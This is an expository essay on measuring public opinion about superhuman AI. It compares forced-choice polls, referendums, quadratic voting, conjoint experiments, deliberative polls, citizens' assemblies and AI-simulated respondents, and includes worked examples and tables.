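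None of these measures concerned superhuman AI. A data center vote decides whether a specific building can go up nearby, where it might raise household electricity bills. A ban on superhuman AI would concern a technology nobody has used, and the ban's supporters would have to convince voters that the danger was real. In that respect, it is more like the slaughterhouse ban, where voters had to give weight to something most of them never see.

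A referendum has the same main limitation as a forced-choice poll. Voters in Joliet couldn't choose data centers with guardrails, which 47% preferred to no data centers in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. A correct prediction of the vote shows that the poll measured how people would respond to the two options offered, but not that either option was their first choice.

### What happens during a campaign

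A lost referendum doesn't prove that an earlier poll was wrong, because people can change their minds during the campaign. Someone who supported background checks in the spring may have learned by November that the measure would also cover some loans of guns between friends. That person could have sincerely supported the general idea in the poll and then sincerely voted against the measure because of its details.

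Money is only part of the explanation. Opponents outspent supporters in Denver, but supporters of background checks spent far more than their opponents in both Maine and Nevada and still did much worse than the national polls suggested. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, also struggled to turn their money into victories.

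Researchers can tell whether voters changed their minds or the poll was bad by asking the same voters about a ballot measure, using its exact wording, at the start of the campaign, just before the election and just after it. If the answers from just before the election match the result and the earlier ones don't, the campaign changed people's minds. If both sets of answers are far from the result, something was wrong with the poll, such as its wording or its sample.

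An accurate poll of first reactions can mislead a legislator deciding whether to propose a ban on superhuman AI, because a bill that starts with 63% support can still lose after the public hears the objections. Before committing to the bill, its sponsors could show a random half of a sample the strongest case against it, alongside their own best arguments, and interview everyone again a month later.

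## Survey questions that record mixed views

Interviewing the same people several times is slow and expensive, but even in a single interview, a pollster can learn more than whether someone torn over superhuman AI would say "yes" or "no". Several question designs fit in an ordinary poll, and they measure different things, such as the strength of a person's reasons, the policy they would choose or how much they care.

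### Rating each side separately

The simplest change, which adds only one question, is to ask respondents to rate separately the reasons for and against building superhuman AI, and to report how many rated both strong.

Many surveys still use a single scale. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to rate AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", with "neither an opportunity nor a risk" at the midpoint. Ruth thinks AI is both, so none of the answers fits her. When the researchers compared people who saw AI as a risk with those who saw it as an opportunity, they left out everyone at the midpoint, including any ambivalent people who had settled for that answer.

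Separate ratings can mislead if the pollster supplies the reasons. A list of vivid dangers and dull benefits will make most people look one-sided. The pollster can avoid this by asking about "the good" and "the harm" without examples, but then won't know what people had in mind. The ratings also don't show what anyone wants done, since two people who rate both the good and the harm as very strong could want opposite laws.

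### Ranking the policies

Pollsters can use a ranking question to find out what people want done. They list the realistic policies and ask respondents to order them from best to worst. For superhuman AI, the list could be a permanent ban, a pause until the technology is safe, mandatory safety standards, and no new rules.

A respondent who ranks four policies shows which one they prefer in each of the six possible pairs. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute compared three policies with three questions, which one ranking question would have replaced. A ranking also gives Joyce, who would accept superhuman AI if engineers could control it, an option close to her view.

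A ranking makes every respondent look consistent. Someone who has never thought about AI policy still has to put the options in some order, and the result looks the same as a considered ranking. Asking people to compare the options in pairs can reveal inconsistent preferences. A ranking also doesn't show how strongly a respondent prefers one option to another. Someone who ranks a pause first and a ban second might find the ban only slightly worse, or might find it intolerable.

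There is little evidence that ranking improves answers. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, argued that ranking questions had made surveys harder without compelling evidence of better results, though they were testing a rival method. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, note that rankings usually stop at about five items. Respondents also may not enjoy ranking. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a test of ways for residents to vote on public spending, in which 75% preferred spreading points across projects and 19% preferred ranking them.

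### Asking how firm an answer is

Pollsters have long known that some answers are firmer than others, but they rarely report the difference. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, quotes a textbook's complaint that sponsors and news organizations treat nonattitudes as real opinions.

In the early 1980s, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich tried to fix this with a "mushiness index". His firm, which ran *Time* magazine's opinion polls, spent two years developing it with the magazine's money. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, an article for animal advocates, lists its four questions:

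- How much does the issue affect you personally?
- Do you have enough information about it?
- How often do you discuss it with family and friends?
- How firm is your position?

*Time* planned to print a visual sign of mushiness beside its poll results, in the hope that other pollsters would copy it. According to MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, the plan came to nothing.

The index would easily separate Curtis, who had never thought about superhuman AI, from Marian, who firmly opposes it. Ruth is harder to classify. The issue affects her through her father's illness, she knows a lot about it, and she talks about it often. Those three answers would suggest a firm opinion, but her fourth would show that she could easily change her mind. Adding up the four answers would hide this, so the question about firmness needs to be reported separately.

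Even that question has limits, because people with mixed feelings can be confident in their views and still change their answers, as some did in the Florida abortion survey.

Pollsters can also ask what would change a person's mind. For example, they could ask opponents of superhuman AI whether they would still oppose it if independent tests showed that engineers could control it. But any follow-up may lead some people to change their answer. Mother Jones' *Poll Flippery Explained* (2009) describes an informal online poll that Dave Munger of the blog Cognitive Daily ran to check this. After each follow-up he tried, at least one person changed their answer.

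A split-ballot experiment can correct for this. Suppose 25% of opponents switch after a follow-up about successful tests, and 10% of a separate random group switch after a follow-up about something irrelevant. Mentioning the tests then accounts for only about 15 percentage points of the switching.

### Votes that people have to buy

Survey respondents can call every issue "very important" when nothing limits how often they say it. The survey version of quadratic voting makes them prioritize by giving each person a budget, usually 100 credits, to spend on votes for or against about ten policies. One vote on a policy takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and *v* votes take *v*².

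The rising price is meant to keep the number of votes a person buys on an issue proportional to how much they care about it. Going from *v* votes to *v* + 1 costs 2*v* + 1 credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. People who want the most from their budget will keep buying votes on an issue until a credit would do more good on another issue. Someone who cares about two issues in the ratio 4 to 3, and about nothing else, would buy 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second (64 + 36 = 100). If every vote cost 1 credit, that person would do best spending all 100 credits on the first issue.

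In February 2016, Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned registered voters to answer a survey using an ordinary seven-point scale, quadratic voting, or both in turn. About 1,050 people completed each version.

| | Ordinary scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

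(The times leave out a 90-second video explaining quadratic voting.)

The extra revisions suggest that people were weighing the issues against each other. Afterwards, respondents could tick the issues on which they wanted information about taking action. People using the ordinary scale did so for 42% of the policies they supported most strongly. Quadratic voting separated people whom the scale had put in the same category. Those who bought three votes for a policy asked for information less often than that, and those who bought more votes asked more often.

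Quarfoot and colleagues also found fewer extreme answers with quadratic voting and suggested that Americans may be less divided than they appear in ordinary polls. That conclusion is weak because the limit on credits forces people to moderate their answers. Four votes on a policy use 16 credits, so nobody can cast at least four votes on more than six of the ten policies, even if they feel strongly about all ten.

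Cavaillé and colleagues ran a more demanding test in October 2018 with 3,551 Americans from a randomly recruited panel. They compared quadratic voting with an ordinary scale and with the same scale plus a question on personal importance. Respondents then decided whether, if they won a $100 lottery prize, they would give part of it to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them did further tasks, including writing to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

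Quadratic votes predicted the donations clearly better than the ordinary scale did. On the later tasks, the link between answers and behavior was at least twice as strong with quadratic voting as with the ordinary scale, though the smaller sample made those estimates less certain. Adding the importance question strengthened the link by at most half, and on each of the six tasks the gain could have been due to chance. The results from the later tasks did not establish that quadratic voting was better than the importance question.

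Quadratic voting also revealed differences hidden by the ordinary scale, on which nearly everyone strongly favored requiring equal pay for women and men. When respondents had to buy votes with credits, women bought more votes on this question than men did.

However, about 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic version, compared with 1% for the others. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that quadratic votes matched people's donation choices better than an ordinary scale did, and that medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. When every vote used the same number of credits, the method did no better than the ordinary scale, so increasing the credits needed for each extra vote seems to be essential. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface meant to reduce the mental effort by having people sort the issues into groups before they vote.

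The main problem with using quadratic voting to ask about superhuman AI is that it measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another, not how strongly they feel about each side. Ruth may buy no votes because her hopes and fears nearly cancel out, and Dale may buy none because he doesn't care. But Quarfoot and colleagues found surprisingly few people with zero votes on an issue, perhaps because respondents used up their last credits on policies they were neutral about. If Dale did that, he could appear to be a mild opponent.

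The results also depend on which policies are listed. A ban on superhuman AI will get fewer votes if it is listed with abortion and gun control than with nine minor issues. If the list includes both a ban and mandatory standards, Ruth can put her credits into standards, so her lack of votes for a ban no longer looks like indifference.

### Choosing between packages of AI rules

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of policy packages whose features vary at random and ask which package they prefer. Researchers then estimate how much a feature affects people's choices by comparing how often they choose packages with and without it.

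Lundgren and Tallberg ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- **Purpose:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation
- **Rule-maker:** government authorities, or technology firms
- **Level:** national, or international

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

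The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose a proposal when one feature changed.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
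| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

(An asterisk marks an effect that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

Overall, safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. But Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that people in all seven countries put safety first is too strong, because the effects in China and India could be due to chance.

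The 12.5 points are also easy to misread. In three-sevenths of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice, and safety proposals necessarily won half the time. Across all pairs, they won about 56%. If *s* is the share they won when the purposes differed:

3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *s* = 56%

With unrounded figures, *s* is about 61%. The same calculation for the United States gives about 65%.

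Participants chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, but this doesn't bias the estimates because features appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, and excluding them left the results much the same.

The experiment provides little evidence about attitudes toward superhuman AI, because none of the proposals mentioned it or included a ban or a pause. People who wanted no regulation still had to choose one of the two proposals, although they could rate both low. People who strongly wanted both safety and innovation were never shown a proposal that offered both.

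### What a conjoint average hides

Very different groups can produce the same conjoint estimate. Safety proposals would win 61% of the time if everyone leaned slightly towards safety. They would also win 61% of the time if 61% of people always chose safety and 39% always chose innovation, or if 22% always chose safety and everyone else ignored the proposals' purpose and split evenly (22% + 78%/2). A legislator would face mild agreement in the first case, a sharp divide in the second and widespread indifference in the third.

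The average can favor an option that most people like less. Suppose 40% of people always choose the safety proposal. The other 60% prefer innovation but care more about who makes the rules and at what level, so they consider purpose only when the proposals match on both.

When the purposes differ, the other two features both match in a quarter of pairs, and the 60% choose innovation in all of these. In the remaining three-quarters, their choice has nothing to do with purpose, so safety wins half. Safety's total share is:

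40% + 60% × (3/4 × 1/2) = 62.5%

This is slightly more than safety won in the real experiment, in a population where 60% would choose innovation if everything else were equal. Lundgren and Tallberg could test for this by counting choices in the pairs that differed only in purpose, which were one in seven, or about 18,000.

Comparing subgroups shows some of the disagreement. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. It was larger among those who saw AI as risky. But these comparisons show only the divisions researchers look for, so they will miss a split between people who are torn and people with one-sided views unless the survey also measures ambivalence.

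### One question replaced by four

A typical forced-choice question might read: "Should companies build superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks?" The answers are "yes" and "no". A pollster could keep the definition and ask four questions instead, each with a "don't know" option:

1. Think only about the good that superhuman AI might do. How strong a reason is that to build it: not at all strong, slightly strong, fairly strong or very strong?
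2. Think only about the harm it might do. How strong a reason is that not to build it? (Same answers.)
3. Please rank these policies from best to worst: ban superhuman AI permanently; pause its development until independent tests show that people can control it; allow its development under mandatory safety standards; add no new rules.
4. If you heard more arguments from both sides, how likely is it that your first choice would change: very likely, fairly likely, not very likely or not at all likely?

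The pollster should randomize the order of questions 1 and 2 and the order of the policies.

Ruth, Dale, Joyce and Curtis all said "no" to the original question, but most of them would answer the new questions differently from one another. Ruth would answer "very strong" twice and Dale "not at all strong" twice. Joyce would rank the pause first, and Curtis could say that he didn't know.

The next table shows invented answers from two imaginary states. In each state, a pollster interviews 1,000 people, and 600 say "no" to the original question. The other rows describe only those 600.

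| Invented answers | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Said "no" | 600 | 600 |
| Strong reasons against only | 510 | 150 |
| Strong reasons on both sides | 60 | 390 |
| Any other pair of ratings | 30 | 60 |
| Ranked the ban first | 450 | 90 |
| Ranked the pause first | 90 | 300 |
| Ranked standards first | 60 | 210 |
| Likely to change their first choice | 60 | 330 |

("Strong" means fairly or very strong.)

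Both states would produce the headline that 60% oppose building superhuman AI. In State A, most of these opponents are firm and want a ban. In State B, most see strong reasons on both sides, and 510 of the 600 opponents would prefer a pause or standards to a ban. If a campaign moved half of the persuadable opponents from "no" to "yes", opposition would fall to 57% in State A and to about 44% in State B.

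The rankings also show which policy could win a majority. Suppose that in both states, the 400 people who said "yes" include 40 who rank the pause first, 260 who rank standards first and 100 who want no new rules. Suppose too that everyone prefers policies closer in strictness to their first choice. In State B, standards would beat the pause by 57% to 43% and also beat the other two policies.

In State A, the ban is the most common first choice, at 45% of all 1,000 people, while only 13% put the pause first. Yet the pause would beat the ban head-to-head by 55% to 45%, because everyone who doesn't rank the ban first prefers the pause to it. The pause would also beat standards by 58% to 42%. A campaign group could truthfully report that a ban was the most popular policy, and its opponents that most people preferred something milder.

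### Whether surveys suit questions about AI

Some researchers doubt that better questions are enough. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and reflected on their own pilot survey in six countries. They argue that surveys reduce people's views to categories that researchers choose, often based on Western assumptions, and that respondents supply data but have no say in the questions or how their answers are used.

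In 38 of the 44 papers, the researchers did not report getting feedback from participants while designing the survey. Fourteen papers claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. Tahaei and colleagues warn that a sample can match the population overall and still misrepresent small groups. They cite health research in Britain, where the estimated smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one survey and 6% in another.

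The review's criticism of fixed categories applies to the four-question version too. Someone might want a public laboratory to build superhuman AI instead of a company, or want an international treaty before anything else, and neither is on the list. Pollsters could partly address this by asking a small group to describe their views in their own words, and then writing the options with that group's help. The review doesn't show that surveys on AI give wrong answers, however, and its example of conflicting results isn't about AI.

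Tahaei and colleagues also note that consultation, the category that includes surveys, is only the fourth of eight rungs on a well-known ladder of citizen participation. Rewording a poll would not give respondents any power over the decision. This is a good reason not to treat polls as a substitute for public involvement, but they can still help show what people think.

Pollsters object that the longer version takes too long. Ratings took about 10 seconds per policy in the 2016 trial of quadratic voting, so four questions would take at least 40 seconds, and ranking is probably slower than rating. A survey that covers 20 subjects doesn't have room for four questions on each. Tired respondents may also answer carelessly, which would add noise to the answers that are supposed to be more informative. One compromise is to ask a random half of the sample the longer version and the other half the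 original question, which also keeps the results comparable with earlier polls.

More questions also give a sponsor more opportunities to steer the result. The sponsor can choose the policies on the list, describe one more attractively, and publish whichever true figure suits its campaign, as the rival groups in State A could. A sponsor can also steer a short questionnaire through its wording. Wilson Quarterly (2001) describes how rival advocacy groups commissioned polls on stem-cell research that year that were worded to favor their own side.

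Openness limits the problem better than brevity does. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses in advance and published the full questionnaire, so readers can see which results they had planned to report. A pollster could similarly commit to a headline measure before the fieldwork and publish how many people gave each of the 24 possible rankings. Anyone could then calculate the result of every pairing, including any the sponsor didn't report.

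## Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and long interviews

Even a well-designed questionnaire may collect answers from people who first heard of superhuman AI a minute earlier. A respondent can rank a pause first without knowing whether engineers could control the technology. Other methods give people information and hours or days to think about it before counting their views.

### How a deliberative poll works

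The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. It surveys a random sample of people before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion. A deliberative poll on superhuman AI would have seven steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and ask whether companies should build superhuman AI, along with questions about people's reasons and knowledge.
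2. They invite people from the sample to a discussion that lasts a day or a weekend, and usually pay them to attend.
3. Participants receive a briefing on the options and the arguments for and against each. An advisory committee with members from opposing sides has checked it.
4. Participants discuss the options in small groups. A moderator keeps everyone involved and offers no opinions.
5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
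6. Participants answer the first survey again in private. They don't have to reach a consensus.
7. A control group that took no part in the discussions answers the same questions, so that researchers can allow for the effect of outside events.

Suppose opposition to superhuman AI falls from 58% to 47% among participants and from 58% to 55% in the control group. Participants' opposition would probably have fallen by 3 points without the deliberation, so the deliberation accounts for the other 8 points of their 11-point drop.

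Fishkin's first national deliberative poll, held in Manchester, England, in 1994, was about crime. The share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

The meaning of such a change depends on what the first survey recorded. Curtis, who had never thought about superhuman AI, would leave with a new opinion, so his second answer wouldn't be a better measurement of one he already held. Joyce would have learned more about the one fact she needs. Ruth would have more of her considerations in mind, and since most of them are against superhuman AI, she would say "no" more reliably while being just as torn. A deliberative poll could therefore produce a larger majority against it without anyone's reasons having changed.

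### Informed choices without a meeting

In the 1980s, the Dutch researchers Peter Neijens, Willem Saris and Jan de Ridder developed a cheaper method, the informed-choice questionnaire, to ask the public how the Netherlands should generate electricity. Respondents work alone, reading experts' descriptions of each option's likely consequences and rating how large an advantage or disadvantage each consequence is. They can add up the ratings before choosing an option, but they don't have to follow the totals.

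Suppose Ruth rates the consequences of two policies on superhuman AI. For mandatory safety standards, she gives +9 to faster medical research, −8 to the remaining chance of losing control and −3 to job losses, for a total of −2. For a pause, she gives −6 to slower research, +7 to a lower chance of losing control and −2 to the risk that another country moves ahead, for a total of −1. She chooses the pause. Unlike a simple vote for the pause, her ratings show that she nearly chose standards and that she saw large benefits and drawbacks in both policies.

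A later Dutch study used the method on carbon capture and storage, which few people knew about. Marjolein de Best-Waldhober and colleagues reported in 2009 that many respondents to an ordinary questionnaire gave opinions on technologies they had just said they had never heard of. Small amounts of insubstantial information changed those opinions within 12 minutes. Most people who took the longer questionnaire were willing to accept large-scale use of the technologies after evaluating the experts' information.

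The method works less well when experts disagree about the consequences. Dutch engineers could estimate a power station's emissions, but nobody can give a comparable estimate of the chance that people would lose control of a superhuman AI. The questionnaire would therefore have to present a range of expert views, and the choice of experts could determine the result.

### Deliberations on AI in 2025

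No published deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have asked whether anyone should build superhuman AI. The closest evidence comes from discussions of more ordinary AI systems.

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab organized the poll with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and describes it in *People Shaping AI*. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing for balance. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents protected users' privacy and asked for approval before completing an action.

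That amounts to conditional permission. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same conclusion, but neither summary gives figures for people's views, so they don't show how many participants changed their minds. Participants may also have held this preference before the discussions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that people preferred agents that ask before acting, even if asking made the agents slower.

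A condition that suits an AI agent may be useless for superhuman AI. Requiring approval for a bank transfer works because the agent can't complete the transfer without it. Joyce wants to know whether people could impose any such requirement on a superhuman system.

Another deliberative poll, in October 2025, was about proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals. The national control group had 273 members and the Colorado control group had 67.

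Samples of this size can detect only large effects. If the lab compared the percentages in the two groups after the event, only a difference of more than about 9 points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, would exceed the usual margin of error. Comparing each person's answers before and after the event would be more precise, but a deliberative poll on superhuman AI would still need several hundred participants to detect a shift of a few points reliably.

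The Swiss assembly held that November went further by having its members write their own proposals. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, gathered 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days, according to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and approved 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

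None of the 20 was a ban or a pause, but the members called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously and summed up their view as "good servant, bad master". At the end, 39 of them completed a questionnaire, and on average they reported a more favorable perception of AI than before. The questionnaire covered only participants, so the discussions may not have caused the whole change.

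The members were also unusual because they had agreed to come. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, 734 people answered a survey, and 177 of those were willing and available to attend. The organizers then drew 40 at random, with adjustments to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and political position. Such adjustments can't correct for differences nobody measured. If people who find AI frightening are less willing to spend two weekends discussing it, an assembly can match the population on education and still be more optimistic about AI.

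So far, deliberation on AI has led towards conditions rather than bans. But nobody has deliberated on the technology that most Americans tell pollsters they oppose, and Meta's forums have mostly been about how to design products. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), the questions at Meta's October 2024 forum included how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". That question gave anyone who would rather have no AI agents little opportunity to say so.

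### AI that interviews people or speaks for them

A deliberative poll can take months to arrange, so researchers have tried using AI for some of the work. The simplest use is interviewing. An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions, as Second Raven's did about what people had pictured, and can talk to thousands of people at once. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of its Claude model in one week in 2025. These people had all chosen to use an AI product, so their interviews can't show what the public thinks.

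An earlier method, the collective dialogue, lets members of a large group respond to one another in writing. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* to write rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Participants read about the issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on a few of one another's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest.

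The researchers then looked for answers with support across social groups. In one dialogue about vaccine debates, two answers each had 55% support overall. One had only 46% support among people under 34, while the other had at least 51% in each of seven groups defined by age, religion and sex. The researchers therefore considered the second answer the better point of consensus. GPT-4 turned such answers into draft rules, which experts and then a new group of participants revised.

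Each of the three trials took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. When a separate sample voted on the finished guidelines, 75% to 81% supported them. That is a real check, but an easy one to pass, because voters judged only one proposal. Ranking answers by their support in every group also favors statements that nobody much dislikes. Applied to superhuman AI, the method might well produce "it must be safe" without settling whether to ban it.

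AI agents can also take a person's place in the discussion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, used three methods to involve 746 Americans in dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In the first, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf with four other agents. In the second, participants spoke for themselves, but the other four speakers were still AI agents playing invented people. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

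On a ten-point scale, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single model. The headline result was that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and speaking for oneself, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58% for people's direct comparison of the three methods and 40% for the ratings they gave during the discussion.

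Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately, but none of these ratings shows whether the agents reached the decision the people would have reached together, because the study had no discussion among humans to compare with. In separate tests with simulated people, an agent had more influence over the budget when its instructions told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. When agents wrote general policy statements instead of dividing a budget, they agreed at the first opportunity. Agents that settle so quickly would poorly represent a public that is split over a ban.

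Other researchers have tried using a language model in place of respondents. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to question about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to answer a long survey as each person would. The model's answers matched 69% of theirs. When the same people repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, so the model reproduced their answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves.

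Simulations based on less information about each person have been less accurate. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within about 2 points of real polls on President Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if they all shared the same bias. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a comparison with 996 Americans in which simulating individuals from their demographic details produced three times the error of asking the model for the overall result. In tests for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers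 look almost universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

| Method | What researchers checked it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective dialogues (Konya and colleagues) | A separate public vote on the guidelines | 75–81% support |
| Agents speaking for people (Anthis and colleagues) | Participants' satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.9, compared with 7.6 for speaking for oneself |
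| Simulations based on two-hour interviews (Park and colleagues) | The same people's survey answers | 69% matched, compared with 81% when people repeated the survey |
| "Digital twins" (Morris and colleagues) | Ordinary polls | About 2 to 12.8 points off |

Simulations are weakest on subjects like superhuman AI, where models have few past polls to learn from. Nearly unanimous simulated answers would also hide the people researchers need to find here, those who see strong reasons on both sides.

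### Should policy follow considered opinion?

Defenders of deliberation point out that most people have little reason to study a policy they can't influence. A legislator who follows an ordinary poll is relying on answers that many respondents would change after an afternoon's reading. Fishkin's method is meant to show what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issue. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. The assembly would be independent of the companies and of national governments, which each have reasons to distrust a rival's promise to slow down.

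Critics reply that this informed public doesn't exist, because only the 40 or 500 participants have deliberated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that real publics form when people who share a problem organize, bargain and go on dealing with one another. Its example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, donors' families and doctors argued over it for about a decade before reaching a compromise that most could accept. Randomly selected people who meet for a weekend don't have to keep dealing with those they disagreed with.

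The kidney example is less helpful for superhuman AI than it seems. The people most affected by transplants knew who they were, while superhuman AI could affect everyone, including people who have never heard of it. Legislators hear from the groups already organized around the issue, which are mainly companies and campaigners. A random sample adds people whom neither represents. There may also not be enough time for a decade of bargaining.

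The objection about the briefing is harder to answer, because participants may learn most of what they know about the subject from the organizers. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the opening presentation on AI, and one of the final proposals asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Participants rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who had been skillfully steered would also give a high rating. The proposal could also have an innocent explanation, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey before the assembly.

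To test this, organizers could have two committees, one led by AI companies and the other by campaigners for a ban, each write a briefing that it considers balanced, and then randomly assign each participant to one of the briefings. The further apart the two groups' views on superhuman AI ended up, the more the result would depend on who wrote the briefing.

The last complaint is that considered opinion does not predict how voters will react. Referendum results can be used to check this, because several governments have put an assembly's recommendation to a vote.

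| Recommendation | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| New voting system, British Columbia | 95% | 58% (2005) |
| New voting system, Ontario | 92% | 37% (2007) |
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland | 79% | 62% (2015) |
| Changing the constitutional ban on abortion, Ireland | 87% | 66% (2018) |

In all four cases, support was lower among voters than in the assembly, by 17 to 55 points. The two Irish proposals passed. British Columbia's fell short of the 60% it needed, and Ontario's lost badly. Irish voters had argued about marriage and abortion for years, but few Canadians had strong feelings about voting systems, and many in Ontario knew little about the proposal when they voted. Superhuman AI is probably closer to the Canadian cases, so a legislator shouldn't expect an assembly's majority to survive a campaign.

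Fishkin accepts that a deliberative poll doesn't predict what people will do. Its result is a recommendation, and a legislator can try to win voters over with the arguments that persuaded the participants. Deliberation can also affect participants' own votes. More than 500 American voters took part in a deliberative poll in 2019. Fishkin and colleagues found that they voted differently from the control group in the 2020 election, but this finding doesn't extend to the millions of voters who didn't take part.

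### Whether polls create the opinion they report

Some sociologists have made a more general objection that also applies to ordinary polls. In 1948, Herbert Blumer argued that pollsters misunderstand how public opinion works. They question isolated individuals and count each answer equally, but officials face organized groups with very unequal power, and opinion forms as those groups argue. On this view, a finding that 58% oppose superhuman AI describes people who have never acted together and may never do so.

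In a 1972 lecture, "Public opinion does not exist", Pierre Bourdieu objected to three assumptions he found in polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He argued that pollsters ask what their clients want to know, and that the resulting percentage makes the client's position appear to have public support. Campaigners who commission a poll on superhuman AI and call the result a mandate are doing much what he described.

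The usual reply to Blumer is that elections also count isolated individuals equally, and officials care a lot about elections. Counting only organized groups would leave out most of the public. Against Bourdieu, a "don't know" option lets people decline a question they have no view on, and the data center votes of 2026 show that polls can detect opposition that exists outside the polls. His objection is stronger for superhuman AI, because nobody has voted on it.

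Deliberation addresses Bourdieu's first assumption by helping people form an opinion before anyone records it. It does less about the third, because the organizers still usually decide what to ask. The Swiss assembly is a partial exception, since its 40 members chose their own five issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the members picked the role of the state, access and education, work, the labeling of human creations, and responsible use.
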